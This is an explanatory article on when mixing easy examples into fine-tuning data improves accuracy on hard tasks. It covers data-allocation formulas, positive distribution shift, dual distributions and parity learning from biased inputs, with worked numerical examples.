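# Mixing easy examples into fine-tuning data: when it improves accuracy on hard tasks

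## What it means to mix easy examples into training data

Fine-tuning means further training a language model that has already learned from a large body of general text. Developers use it to make the model better at a particular kind of task. For a hard task, hard examples are the obvious choice of training data because they look most like the problems the model will be given later. Mixing in easy examples makes the data less like those problems, but developers do it in the hope that the model will get better at solving them.

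Suppose a developer wants a model to solve hard competition math problems, will judge it only on those, and has room for 10,000 training examples. The *target distribution* is the set of problems the developer will judge the model on, including the proportion of each kind, such as geometry or number theory. The *training distribution* is the equivalent for the training set. If all 10,000 examples are competition problems in the same proportions as the target, the two distributions match. If the developer replaces 3,000 of them with school exercises, the distributions differ, and any such difference is a *distribution shift*. The share of easy examples, here 30%, is the *mixing fraction*.

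The order of the examples is a separate choice. The developer can shuffle the 7,000 hard and 3,000 easy problems together throughout training, which is a *fixed mixture*, or train on the easy problems first and the hard ones afterwards, which is a *curriculum*. Both can use the same 10,000 examples, so a gain from a curriculum could come from the easy examples themselves or from placing them early. A mixture can also have more than two difficulty levels. *LPDS* (2026) tests models on variations of maths problems that keep the logic of the original. Its best training mixture for the 8-billion-parameter model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct contained 20% low-difficulty, 30% middle-difficulty and 50% high-difficulty problems.

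### Learning from solutions and learning from attempts

In *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), each example is a problem together with a solution, and the solution usually includes a *chain of thought*, the intermediate steps that lead to the answer. Training adjusts the model so that it becomes more likely to produce that solution, token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one). Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Data Difficulty and the Generalization–Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning*, write the loss, the quantity that training pushes down, as the average over the T tokens of the solution:

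loss = −(1/T) × [log p(token 1) + … + log p(token T)]

Here p is the probability the model gives to each correct token, given the problem and the tokens before it. If every correct token gets probability 0.5, the loss is 0.69, and at 0.9 it is 0.11.

*Reinforcement learning* (RL) requires a way to check the final answer, but no worked solution. *ReSyn* (2026) describes the process: the model attempts a problem several times, a program gives each attempt a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if not, and an update then makes the correct attempts more probable and the incorrect ones less so. The program doesn't grade the intermediate steps, so the model is free to find its own route to the answer, which *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Quantum Reasoning* (2026) describes as an advantage.

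This difference matters for easy examples. An SFT example includes a solution, which the model can imitate even when the problem is far too hard for it to solve. In RL, if every attempt at a problem fails, the model receives only zero rewards. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) point out in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* that zero rewards produce zero gradients, so the model doesn't change.

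### Three comparisons

Whether easy examples helped depends on what the developer would have done otherwise. Three comparisons are common, and a result from one does not carry over to the others.

**Easy examples in place of hard ones.** The developer trains one model on 7,000 hard and 3,000 easy problems and another on 10,000 hard ones. Because both training sets are the same size, the mixture cannot do better because of extra data or longer training. If it does worse, the easy examples helped less than the hard ones they replaced would have, but they may still have helped a lot. In *SalamandraTA at WMT 2026 Terminology Shared Task* (2026), a study of machine translation, accuracy on specialist terms rose from 78.7% with no hard examples to 89.9% with only hard ones, using the same amount of data. A training set with only a quarter hard examples already achieved 71% of that gain, so the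 last hard examples added far less than the first.

Training sets with the same number of examples can also take different amounts of computing time to generate. In *Pre-Generating Multi-Difficulty PDE Data for Few-Shot Neural PDE Solvers*, Choudhary, Singh and colleagues (2025) trained neural networks to predict fluid flow. Each training example came from a slow numerical simulation, and the hard flows took longest to simulate. With the total fixed at 800 examples, a training set with 10% hard flows recovered most of the performance of an all-hard set, and in one setting it took 8.9 times less computing time to generate. The easy examples did not help more than the same number of hard ones, but they helped more per hour of simulation.

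Swapping in easy examples can also change more than difficulty. School exercises may add variety that the competition problems lacked, and that variety could account for the gain. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) addresses this with an experiment that held constant the training budget, the share of the hardest problems and the number of distinct difficulty levels, and varied only whether the remaining levels included simple problems. Including them still raised accuracy on hard problems substantially.

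**Easy examples on top.** Here the developer keeps all 10,000 hard problems, adds 3,000 easy ones, and compares the result with training on the 10,000 alone. This comparison suits someone who has run out of hard problems but has easy ones available. It is weak evidence that easiness itself helps, because the larger set also means more training steps, and any 3,000 further examples might have done as well. A control group that receives the same number of other examples addresses this. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) compares repeating an equal number of easy, random or hard examples in the fine-tuning data. Repeating hard examples gave the best results, and repeating easy ones made the model worse. Choudhary and colleagues tested new examples instead of repeated ones, adding up to 3,200 easy, medium or hard flows to 200 hard ones.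 Extra hard flows reduced the error most per example, though they also required the most resources.

**Easy examples alone.** The developer trains only on school exercises and tests on competition problems. Good performance under these conditions is called *easy-to-hard generalisation*, and it matters most where nobody can supply reliable answers to the hard problems. This comparison is weak evidence about mixing, because easy data that fails alone may work well in a mix if a few hard examples can supply what it lacks. The fluid-flow networks followed this pattern. They did poorly on hard flows after training only on easier ones, and improved sharply once a tenth of the data was hard.

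Removing the hard problems from a dataset also makes it smaller, so a change in accuracy could come from the difficulty of the remaining problems or from the size of the dataset. *Limits of Difficulty Scaling* (2026) compared RL on the three easier levels of the MATH benchmark with RL on all five. To separate the two effects, it also included a model trained on a random sample of the full set, equal in size to the easy part.

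### The case for matching the target

The standard argument for training on the target distribution is statistical. The developer wants to reduce the target loss, which is the average loss over all problems in the target distribution. Nobody can compute that, so training reduces the average loss on the available examples. Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation*, state the textbook result that if the examples come from the target distribution, this average is an unbiased estimate of the target loss. This means that for any fixed model, the estimate equals the target loss on average over repeated draws of the data. Under *covariate shift*, where the mix of problems changes but the correct answer to each problem does not, the estimate becomes biased.

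Suppose that a model has an average loss of 2.0 on competition problems and 0.5 on school exercises. The target distribution contains only competition problems, so the target loss is 2.0. On a mixture of 7,000 competition problems and 3,000 exercises, the average loss is 0.7 × 2.0 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 1.55, which is too low, and training can lower it further by improving the model on exercises that will never appear on the test. The usual correction is importance weighting, which multiplies the loss on each example by the ratio of its probability under the target distribution to its probability under the training distribution. The ratio is 1/0.7, or about 1.43, for a competition problem and zero for a school exercise. The weighted estimate is unbiased, but it ignores the easy examples. By this reasoning they are wasted, because the developer is left with 7,000 hard problems when all 10,000 examples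 could have been hard.

In *Shift is Good*, Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025) describe a deeply rooted, unspoken assumption in research on distribution shift that training on the target distribution is ideal, and that any departure from it is a compromise developers make because target data are scarce or expensive. They call the opposite case *positive distribution shift*, where training on a different distribution gives better results on the target than training on the target distribution itself.

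This can happen because an unbiased estimate is only guaranteed to be correct for a fixed model, on average over many draws. A developer has one draw, and training picks the model that fits it best. *Statistical Learning Theory*, a set of lecture notes by Sutherland (2025), gives an example in which polynomials are fitted to noisy points from a cubic curve. A polynomial of degree 3 has a squared error of 0.23 on the training points and 0.34 on test points. At degree 14, the training error falls to 0.00 and the test error rises above 778,000. The degree-14 polynomial has fitted the noise, which is called *overfitting*, even though there was no distribution shift.

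Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, give the bookkeeping for this. They split a trained model's excess error, the amount by which it falls short of the best possible predictor, into three parts:

excess error = approximation error + estimation error + optimisation error

Approximation error is the shortfall of even the best model of the chosen type. Estimation error comes from having a finite number of examples, and optimisation error comes from stopping before training has found the model that fits them best. Matching the training data to the target makes the training loss measure the right quantity, but estimation and optimisation error can still be large. Mixing in easy examples improves the result if it reduces either of these by more than the error its bias adds. Which part of the error is largest depends on whether "room for 10,000 examples" is a limit on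 data or on computing time. Bottou and Bousquet distinguish problems where examples run out first, so the developer can train until optimisation error is negligible, from problems where computing time runs out first and optimisation error remains.

### What counts as easy

In most datasets, easy and hard examples are not as easy to tell apart as school exercises and competition problems, so researchers have used several measures to sort examples by difficulty.

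The oldest measures of difficulty come from people: the school grade for which a question was written, or an expert's rating. Where they exist, they are easy to use and interpret, but they describe difficulty for humans. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) found in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* that this corresponds only loosely to difficulty for language models. Solution length is another convenient measure, on the idea that a problem with more steps offers more chances to go wrong, though a long solution may just be wordy. In their fine-tuning study, Liu and colleagues sorted problems by the length of the reference chain of thought and checked the measure by having a 72-billion-parameter maths model attempt each problem 32 times. The model succeeded less often on problems with longer solutions.

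A more direct approach is to measure how well the model itself does on a problem, using either its loss on the reference solution or its *pass rate*, the fraction of its attempts that are correct. A model that succeeds in 24 of 32 attempts has a pass rate of 0.75. Prakash and Buvanesh use a minimal version, in which a problem is easy if the untrained model can produce a correct answer at all. Measuring pass rates takes computing time, and the results go out of date as the model improves. A score of 0 out of 32 also doesn't show whether the model is close to solving a problem or has no chance of solving it.

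Item response theory, a method from educational testing, pools the results of many test-takers and estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each test-taker together. Its simplest form is the Rasch model:

P(correct) = 1/(1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

In the Rasch model, the probability that a student solves a problem depends only on the gap between the student's ability and the problem's difficulty. On a problem of difficulty −1, a weak model with ability 0 succeeds with probability 0.73 and a strong model with ability 2 succeeds with probability 0.95. On a problem of difficulty 2, the probabilities are 0.12 and 0.50. Kordi and colleagues treated language models as the students and took their results from a public leaderboard. For the MATH benchmark, they had answers from 4,437 models to 1,324 problems, and they sorted the problems into ten groups from easiest to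 hardest. The Rasch model assumes that the ranking of problems by difficulty is the same for every language model, so it can't represent a problem that is easy for one language model and hard for another of equal ability.

Difficulty depends on the model, whichever measure is used. In the example above, the weak model has almost no chance of solving the problem of difficulty 2, while the strong model has about a 50% chance. A "30% easy" mixture can therefore mean quite different things for two models, and studies may reach different conclusions about easy data partly because they define "easy" differently.

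### Five ways in which easy examples might help

A fixed amount of training may help more if part of it moves from hard problems, which the model has already seen many of, to simpler ones it has hardly practised. Easy examples may also make optimisation easier by exposing a pattern that ordinary training could not find in hard examples within a reasonable time. Medvedev, Attias and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Distribution Shift as a Framework for Understanding Tractable Learning*, argue that this is often the main benefit. When there is little data, a model may overfit less when trained on easy solutions than on hard ones. Easy examples may also limit forgetting, the loss of old abilities during new training. For this reason, the document-reading model in *MinerU2.5-Pro* (2026) was trained on ordinary documents alongside 192,000 hard samples. In RL, easy examples may provide a usable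 reward signal, because a model that sometimes succeeds has correct attempts to learn from.

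## Why the best training proportions can differ from the test proportions

Medvedev and colleagues open *Shift is Good* with the example of a student who has 100 hours to prepare for an exam that will be 90% European history and 10% Chinese history. The student finds both subjects equally hard, and studying one doesn't help with the other. Studying European history for 90 hours and Chinese history for 10 is not the best split if the error rate on a subject after n hours of study is 1/n, a rate that many standard learning problems follow.

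With 90 and 10 hours, the error rate is 1/90 on European history and 1/10 on Chinese history. Weighting each by its share of the exam gives the overall error:

0.9 × 1/90 + 0.1 × 1/10 = 1.00% + 1.00% = 2.00%

With 75 and 25 hours, it is lower:

0.9 × 1/75 + 0.1 × 1/25 = 1.20% + 0.40% = 1.60%

The gain comes from diminishing returns. At the 90/10 split, one more hour of Chinese history lowers the exam error by about 0.1 percentage points, while one less hour of European history raises it by only about 0.011 points. Moving hours from European to Chinese history therefore lowers the error until the two effects are equal, at 75/25.

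### The allocation formula

The same reasoning works for any test made of separate kinds of problems, or components. Let p_k be the share of component k in the test, q_k its share in the training data, and N the total number of training examples. Suppose that the error on component k after n examples is A_k/n^α. A larger A_k means more error at any given amount of data, and a larger α means that the error falls faster. If there is no transfer, so that examples from one component have no effect on the others, the test error is

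L(q) = sum over k of p_k × A_k / (q_k N)^α

The best shares make L as small as possible while adding up to 1. At the optimum, moving a tiny share from one component to another must leave L unchanged. The benefit of a little more data must therefore have the same value, λ, for every component:

α × p_k × A_k / (N^α × q_k^(1+α)) = λ

Since α, N and λ do not vary between components, q_k^(1+α) must be proportional to p_k A_k. Taking the root gives the formula:

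q_k ∝ (p_k A_k)^(1/(1+α))

In the exam example, the A values are equal and α is 1, so the hours follow the square roots of 0.9 and 0.1, which are in the ratio 3 to 1. If α is 1/2, the exponent in the formula becomes 2/3 and the best split is about 81/19. Switching from the test proportions to this split lowers the error only from 12.65% to 12.29%. (A figure caption in *Shift is Good* misprints this α as 2.) When the A values are equal, the best split is closer to the test proportions if the learning curve is flatter.

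The formula is older than *Shift is Good*. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues derived it in *Representation Matters* (2021) for training data drawn from several groups of people or images. They trace the question of optimal allocation back to Neyman's 1934 work on surveys.

The gains from using different training proportions can be larger when the test has many rare components. Medvedev and colleagues consider one large component and 99 small ones of equal size, with α = 0.28. The best split reaches the same error with up to about 25% fewer examples than a split that matches the test proportions. If the large component makes up 70% of the test, the formula gives it only about 42% of the training data.

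They also consider pure memorisation, where the model fails on an item until it has seen it once and never fails afterwards. If the k-th most common item appears in the test with a frequency proportional to k^(−1.5), the error after N training examples falls as N^(−1/3) when the training proportions match the test, and as N^(−1/2) with the best proportions. Reducing the error tenfold then takes about 100 times as much data instead of 1,000 times. The best proportions leave out the rarest items, because training on one of them would reduce the test error too little.

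Medvedev and colleagues also prove that some mismatch is almost always better. If there are at least three independent components and training data make a difference to at least one of them, matching is optimal only for exceptional test proportions, such as equal shares of components with identical learning curves. The theorem doesn't give the size of the benefit, which may be negligible. When Rolf and colleagues varied the proportions of two groups in five real datasets, the overall loss changed little across the middle of the range. For the two image datasets, it rose sharply when one group was nearly absent.

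### What the formula gives easy problems

If the components are difficulty levels, hard problems presumably have a larger A, meaning more error remains after the same number of training examples. For example, a test might have equal shares of easy and hard problems, with α = 1, A = 1 for easy problems and A = 4 for hard ones. The square roots of the A values are in the ratio 1 to 2, so the best training set is two thirds hard problems. With 100 training examples, the test error is 5.0% for an equal split and 4.5% for the best one.

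A component can also gain share by being rare in the test, and this can work in favour of easy problems. With the same values of A and α, the formula gives:

| Easy problems in the test | Best share of easy problems in training |
|---|---|
| 50% | 33% |
| 20% | 20% |
| 10% | 14% |
| 1% | 5% |
| 0% | 0% |

When easy problems make up less than 20% of the test, the effect of their rarity is larger than the effect of their easiness, so the formula gives them a larger share of the training data than they have of the test. But the easy examples only improve accuracy on the easy problems in the test. If the test has no easy problems, the optimal share of easy examples is zero, whatever the values of A and α.

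The error can also fall at a different rate on hard problems than on easy ones. *Shift is Good* shows that if the exponents differ, the best mixture gives almost the whole budget to the components with the smallest α as N grows. If the error falls as 1/n on easy problems and as 1/√n on hard ones, the best easy share shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/4), so a dataset 10,000 times larger needs an easy share ten times smaller. *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (Dai and Zheng, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about general training data from sources such as code and books. In its model, the sources depend on each other because they share basic skills and compete for the network's limited capacity, but the best mixture still shifts towards the sources that are harder to learn.

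"Harder" here must mean slower to learn, because the formula assumes that enough training examples will bring every error down to zero. If the model can't learn a type of problem, its error on that type stays constant however many examples the developer adds, so the best share for those examples is zero. The formula therefore supports training on hard problems that the model can still learn, not necessarily the hardest ones available.

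The formula also requires learning curves, which are difficult to estimate. Rolf and colleagues fitted curves to a pilot sample of 5,000 book reviews from two genres and used them to choose the proportions of a larger training set, aiming to minimise the loss on whichever genre did worse. For a new set of 40,000 reviews, the recommended share of one genre ranged from almost zero to 82% across ten repetitions. They also found that the exponents differed between groups, although the simple formula assumes they are equal.

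The formula also gives the increase in error from replacing hard examples with easy ones when the target is purely hard. If easy examples replace 3,000 of 10,000 hard ones, the error on hard problems rises by a factor of (10/7)^α, which is an increase of 43% if α is 1, 20% if α is 1/2, and about 10% if α is 0.28. Easy examples can therefore improve accuracy on a purely hard target only if another effect outweighs this increase. They might teach something that transfers to hard problems, make a rule easier to learn, or come with solutions that contain fewer mistakes.

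### Hard problems made of simple steps

So far, each problem has belonged to one component. But a hard maths problem may require many separate skills, so the test can require a skill even if it includes no easy problem that uses only that skill. Medvedev and colleagues apply their analysis to this case and describe it as a significant motivation for their work.

In their model, a problem is a chain of k steps, each using one skill, and the language model writes out the result of every step as a chain of thought. For simplicity, they assume that the chance of getting a step right depends only on the skill, and that the skills in a problem are drawn independently. If the average accuracy per step is p̄, the accuracy on the whole problem is p̄^k. At 99% per step, a model solves about 61% of 50-step problems, and at 99.9% it solves about 95%. The average accuracy per step depends on how the training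 data are divided among the skills, so the earlier analysis applies to skills instead of problems.

To test this, the researchers created 100,000 artificial skills. Each skill is a random function that maps each digit from 0 to 9 to a digit in the same range, and is named with three random English tokens. The skills are unrelated, so the model has to memorise a million input–output pairs. Each target problem gives a starting digit and a chain of 10 to 50 skills. Some skills appear in these problems far more often than others.

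With the frequencies in the paper's appendix, the rarest 90,000 skills account for only about 5% of steps. But a 30-step problem has a nearly 80% chance of containing at least one of them, so a model that knows only the common skills will fail on most long problems.

The researchers trained two versions of a network similar to GPT-2, with about 50 million parameters. One version saw only target problems with their worked steps. For the other, 70% of the training sequences consisted of target problems and 30% consisted of one-step examples in which every skill was equally likely. Because one-step examples are so short, they still made up the great majority of the examples in the mixture.

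The mixture needed less than half as much training text to reach the same error, averaged over five runs:

| Length of test problems | Error reached | Target problems only | With one-step examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 skills | 6.5% | 4.1 billion tokens | 1.7 billion tokens |
| 30 skills | 12% | 4.1 billion tokens | 1.6 billion tokens |
| 50 skills | 13% | 3.8 billion tokens | 1.8 billion tokens |

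One-step examples helped even though every test problem had at least ten steps and there was no transfer between skills. They could help because the hard problems gave the model too little practice on rare skills.

It is less clear whether easiness itself contributed. The added examples had only one step, but rare skills also appeared in them much more often than in the target problems. The experiment didn't include long chains with equally likely skills, which would also have provided practice on rare skills, or one-step examples with the original skill frequencies, which would have isolated the effect of length. It therefore can't separate the two explanations. For a developer, the result suggests choosing easy problems that use skills the hard problems rarely exercise. School exercises that repeat the most common steps wouldn't have this advantage.

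### When components share what they teach

Transfer seems the most natural reason for easy examples to help, since a model that practises algebra on school exercises may need the same algebra in competition problems. *Shift is Good* includes a standard model of transfer, in which the error on component k has two parts. Leaving out small constants, it is

A0_k / N^α + A1_k / n_k^α

The first part depends on the total number of examples, N, and the second only on n_k, the number from the component itself. Rolf and colleagues give the example of a linear model in which two groups share the same slopes but have different intercepts. Every example helps estimate the slopes, but only a group's own examples help estimate its intercept.

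Adding this kind of transfer does not change the best proportions. When N is fixed, the shared part of the error is the same for every mixture, so only the second part depends on the proportions, and the earlier formula applies with A1 in place of A. For a purely hard target, the best share of easy examples is still zero, because a hard example teaches the shared part just as well and also teaches what is specific to hard problems.

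Under this model, adding easy examples reduces the error on hard tasks if the developer keeps all the hard ones. Adding 3,000 easy examples to 10,000 hard ones raises N and leaves the number of hard examples unchanged. With α = 1, the shared part of the error falls by 23% and the specific part stays the same. If the 3,000 easy examples replaced hard ones instead, the shared part would stay the same and the specific part would rise by 43%, so the total error would increase.

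Replacing hard examples with easy ones helps only if the easy examples teach the shared part better than the hard ones do. Medvedev and colleagues expect such unequal transfer to be common in practice and say it could produce even larger benefits from mismatch, but they do not analyse it. *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures* (2025) fits the loss on a chosen target as a function of each data source's share. The target need not be one of the sources, so the best mixture can include a source solely because training on it reduces the loss on other data.

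In some cases, the training proportions may hardly matter. In *Representation Invariance and Allocation*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned image and text classifiers on datasets of fixed size while varying one group's share from 0% to 100%. A chest X-ray model did equally well on older patients whether or not its fine-tuning data included any, but a skin-lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source when its data included none. How much a group's share mattered depended largely on how far apart the two groups were in the pretrained model's internal representations. These groups were not difficulty levels, but the finding suggests that easy and hard problems might be nearly interchangeable for a model that represents them similarly. Easy examples would then do little harm, but they would have no advantage over hard ones.

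### Earlier results on mismatched training data

The allocation formula gives no training data to a component that never appears in the test. Earlier work found exceptions in models where every example affects the same set of parameters. *Mismatched Training and Test Distributions Can Outperform Matched Ones* (González and Abu-Mostafa, 2015) showed that training on a distribution that differs from the test distribution can reduce test error, even when nothing is known about the function to be learned.

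González's (2015) thesis, *Optimal Data Distributions in Machine Learning*, compared 31 distributions of a single input variable. For each pair of training and test distributions, its classification experiment used 1,000 random target functions and 100 datasets per function. Mismatched training did better than matched training in a majority of runs for 14% of the pairs. In a similar regression experiment, it gave a lower expected error in 21% of mismatched pairs with 500 training points and in 30% with 100. An arbitrary mismatch was therefore usually worse than matching, so any benefit depends on which mismatch is chosen.

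González and Abu-Mostafa define the *dual distribution* as the training distribution with the lowest expected test error for a given test distribution. The expectation averages over possible target functions, so finding the dual doesn't require knowing the right answers in advance. González (2015) gives an example with five possible inputs and three training points in the thesis chapter *The dual distribution*. The test uses three inputs equally often and never uses the other two. The dual distribution places about 42% of the training data on the two unused inputs and none on one of the tested inputs, and the expected squared error falls from 1.58 to 1.14 times the noise variance.

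This happens because the model fits a combination of one sine and one cosine, so its values at two of the tested inputs, −3/4 and 1/4, are always equal in size and opposite in sign. Training on one therefore also determines the model's value at the other. Three points drawn from the test distribution have a one in three chance of leaving the function undetermined, and González assigns such draws the largest finite error. With the dual distribution, this chance falls to about 18%. Much of the dual distribution's advantage in this example therefore comes from avoiding such draws, which matters much less with thousands of examples.

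In larger simulations with 100 training points, the dual distribution reduced the error by 46.3% for one exponential test distribution, 21.4% for a narrow Gaussian and 0.5% for a uniform one. González also reweighted the training data in 17 real datasets to approximate the dual distribution. The error fell in all six classification tasks, for example from 27.5% to 25.7% on a breast cancer dataset, but the gains in the 11 regression tasks were small, and three showed none. Reweighting reduces the effective size of the dataset because it makes some examples count for less. The method also needs much more computation when there are many input variables, because it computes the distribution over a grid that grows exponentially with their number.

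Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan, in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Kernel Regression* (2021), extended the approach to kernel regression, which makes predictions based on the similarity between a new input and the training examples. Very wide neural networks behave like kernel regression under certain conditions. The researchers derived a formula for the average test error under any pair of training and test distributions, then adjusted the training distribution step by step to reduce that error.

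They applied this to telling handwritten 8s from 9s, with a test that used all the images equally often. With 30 training examples, the best distribution favoured typical digits, close to the centre of their class, over unusual ones. If typical images are also easy ones, this result supports using easy examples more than anything in the allocation formula does. With more training data, the best distribution became flatter, favouring typical digits less, and a distribution tuned for a small training set could do worse than the alternatives for a larger one.

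A linear regression example shows why simpler data can help when examples are scarce. The inputs had 120 dimensions, and the target depended on 60 of them, but mostly on 40. With fewer than 60 examples, training data that varied only along those 40 gave better results than data that varied along all 60, because the model had fewer coefficients to estimate. With plenty of examples, the data that varied along all 60 gave better results, because a model trained on the simpler data could not learn how the other 20 affected the target.

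Canatar and colleagues' formula requires the exact test distribution and the target function, whereas the dual distribution doesn't require the target function. Its derivation uses the replica method from statistical physics, which is not fully rigorous, but the predictions matched their experiments, including some with trained networks 2,000 units wide. The formula applies to neural networks only when they behave like kernel regression. Finding the best fit to the training data is then a straightforward calculation, as it is in González's regression models. The theory therefore doesn't cover cases where a network could represent the right rule but ordinary training fails to find it, and where easier inputs might help training succeed.

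## How easier inputs can make a hard rule learnable

A few hundred examples contain enough information to identify some rules, but no known method can find these rules from the examples in a reasonable time. Easier inputs can make such rules learnable.

### The parity problem

The standard example is the parity problem. Each input is a list of d bits, each +1 or −1, and the label is the product of the bits in k hidden positions. If the hidden positions are 2, 5 and 7, the label is x2 × x5 × x7, which is −1 when an odd number of those three bits are −1. The learner sees labeled inputs and has to predict the labels of new ones. In the target distribution, inputs are *uniform*, meaning that each bit is equally likely to be +1 or −1, independently of the others.

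With 25 hidden positions out of 50, there are about 126 trillion possible hidden sets. On uniform inputs, a wrong set predicts the correct label half the time, so each example rules out about half of the remaining wrong sets. After 60 examples, the true set is almost certainly the only one left. If label noise flips each label with probability η = 0.05, the true set matches about 95% of the labels and a wrong one about 50%, so a few hundred examples are still enough to tell them apart.

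The difficulty is finding the true set without trying all 126 trillion. Without noise, each example gives a linear equation, and a computer can solve about d of them by Gaussian elimination, the school method for simultaneous equations. A wrong label can make the solution wrong. With 50 bits and 5% noise, about 8% of batches of 50 examples contain no wrong label, so the computer can try again with other examples. With 1,000 bits at the same noise rate, only about 5 in 10^23 batches of 1,000 contain no wrong label.

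Better methods exist, but they are still slow. According to *Strongly Refuting Semirandom Linear Systems in Subexponential Time* (2026), an algorithm by Blum, Kalai and Wasserman needs time and examples that grow roughly as 2^(d/log d), which is only slightly better than exponential. *Towards Worst-case Hardness for Low-Noise LPN* (Aggarwal, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes the hardness of learning parity with noise as a foundational assumption of cryptography, but nobody has proved it. The difficulty also depends on the details of the problem. *A Short Note on Algorithms For The Noisy k-XOR Problem* (Bangachev, 2026) studies a related problem in which each equation involves only a few unknowns. Efficient algorithms solve it for some combinations of noise and sample size, but its difficulty for others is unknown.

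Parities are also hard for gradient descent, which improves a network through small changes that each reduce the average loss. On uniform inputs, a partly correct parity does not reduce that loss, since a model that multiplies 24 of the 25 hidden bits still predicts the label correctly only half the time. Theorists study this limitation with *statistical queries*, where a learner sees only averages over the data, each with a small error. Even without label noise, the work such a learner must do grows at least as fast as d raised to a power proportional to k.

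### What biased inputs reveal

Suppose that each bit in the training inputs is +1 more often than −1, so that its average value is μ instead of 0. A learner can then measure how strongly each bit correlates with the label by multiplying the two and averaging over the examples. For the rule x2 × x5 × x7, the calculation for a hidden bit and for another bit is:

average of label × x2 = average of x5 × x7 = μ²

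average of label × x1 = average of x1 × x2 × x5 × x7 = μ⁴

The hidden bit x2 drops out of the first line because x2 × x2 is always 1. For k hidden bits, the same argument gives μ^(k−1) for a hidden bit and μ^(k+1) for any other bit.

With k = 3 and μ = 0.5, these values are 0.25 and 0.0625. Over 1,000 examples, the random error in each average is about 0.03, so the hidden bits are easy to distinguish from the others. On uniform inputs, μ is 0, and both values are 0 whenever k is at least 2. Once the learner knows the hidden positions, it can label uniform inputs too, because the same rule applies.

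The amount of bias has to suit the rule:

| Hidden bits (k) | Average bit value (μ) | Correlation, hidden bit | Correlation, other bit | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.1875 |
| 25 | 0.5 | 0.00000006 | 0.00000001 | 0.00000004 |
| 25 | 0.96 | 0.375 | 0.346 | 0.029 |
| 25 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A bias that works well for 3 hidden bits is useless for 25. The gap is largest when μ² = (k−1)/(k+1), where k is the number of hidden bits, which gives μ = 0.71 for 3 hidden bits and 0.96 for 25. At μ = 1, the inputs are easiest, but every bit is +1, so they contain no information about the rule.

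At μ = 0.96, an input of 50 bits contains one −1 on average. If it contains exactly one, the label shows whether that bit is one of the hidden bits. In *Provable Advantage of Curriculum Learning on Parity Targets with Mixed Inputs*, Abbe, Cornacchia and Lotfi (2023) suggest treating the number of −1 bits as the length of the problem, because multiplying by +1 changes nothing. By that measure, biased inputs are shorter problems than uniform inputs, which have an average length of 25.

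### The positive distribution shift framework

In their 2026 paper on positive distribution shift, Medvedev and colleagues turn this idea into a general definition. The learner trains on examples from one distribution, labelled by the true rule, and its error counts only on the target distribution. It succeeds if, for every ε above zero,

average target error after training ≤ lowest target error of any rule in the class + ε

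The class is the set of rules under consideration, such as all parities on d bits. The definition also includes the number of training examples and the running time. In the interesting cases, both stay manageable even though no efficient method is known for training on the target distribution alone.

Their theorem for parities uses a fixed mixture. In half the examples, each bit is −1 with probability 1/d, so the average bit value is 1 − 2/d. The other half are uniform. An efficient algorithm then learns any parity, for any target distribution and any label noise η below 1/2, from a number of examples of order

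d² × log(2d/ε) / (1 − 2η)²

The correlations explain most of this bound. With this bias, the gap in correlation between hidden and other bits is about 4/d times a factor that never falls far below 0.135, and detecting a gap of order 1/d takes about d² examples. Noise multiplies every correlation by 1 − 2η, so the bound has (1 − 2η)² in its denominator. Noise raises the number of examples needed by less than a quarter at η = 0.05, and multiplies it by 25 at η = 0.4.

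To test whether ordinary training also benefits, the researchers trained a two-layer network with 1,024 hidden units on a parity of 25 bits out of 50, with label noise of 0%, 2% or 5%. In the biased half of the mixture, μ was 0.96. Each of a million training steps used 64 new examples, so the network saw 64 million of about 10^15 possible inputs and could not have memorised the answers. It learned far more efficiently from the mixture than from uniform inputs. A network trained only on biased inputs did not work on uniform ones.

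Training only on biased inputs probably fails because these inputs rarely have more than one or two −1 bits, so a network can do well on them by adding up the hidden bits, without learning what happens when a dozen of them are −1. An algorithm designed for parities could manage with biased inputs alone because the product rule is built into it, but a network needs uniform examples to learn that the rule is a product.

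At this size, repeated Gaussian elimination would also have found the hidden bits. The experiment therefore shows that the mixture helps gradient descent, not that it removes a barrier that stops every algorithm. Medvedev and colleagues prove a result for gradient descent with a slightly different mixture, but it covers a simplified procedure that trains the two layers one after the other and uses knowledge of k to choose the initial weights and training settings. Their bound on the number of examples grows as d⁹, which for 50 bits is about 2 × 10^15 before any constants, vastly more than the network in the experiment needed.

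The benefit extends beyond pure parities. In another experiment, the label was the product of seven hidden bits, with its sign reversed if two further hidden bits were both −1. In half of the training data, each bit had its own randomly chosen bias, and the other half was uniform. Training on this mixture again worked much better than training on uniform data alone. With a smaller rule of the same kind, the mixture's advantage grew with input length.

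### Training data that give away the answer

The definition allows the person choosing the training distribution to know the correct rule, so that person can encode a description of the rule in the choice of inputs. Pérez-Guijarro (2025), in *Limitations of Using Identical Distributions for Training and Testing*, describes a simple code. Input number 0 appears with some probability p if the first bit of the description is 0, and with probability 2p if it is 1. Each later input encodes the next bit in the same way. A learner that counts how often each input appears can recover the full description without looking at any labels.

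Medvedev and colleagues prove that, with this freedom, gradient descent can learn any rule that a circuit of moderate size can compute, if the network is specially designed to decode the message. They call this a form of cheating. Label noise doesn't increase the number of examples required, because the network doesn't use the labels.

A stricter version of their definition lets the training distribution depend on the target distribution and the class of possible rules, but not on which rule is correct. The parity theorem meets this condition because the same mixture works for every hidden set. But the stricter version can't make every rule learnable. It gives the learner no more power than choosing a list of inputs in advance and asking for their labels. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, there are small circuits that no efficient learner could reconstruct even if it could choose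 each input after seeing the labels of the previous ones.

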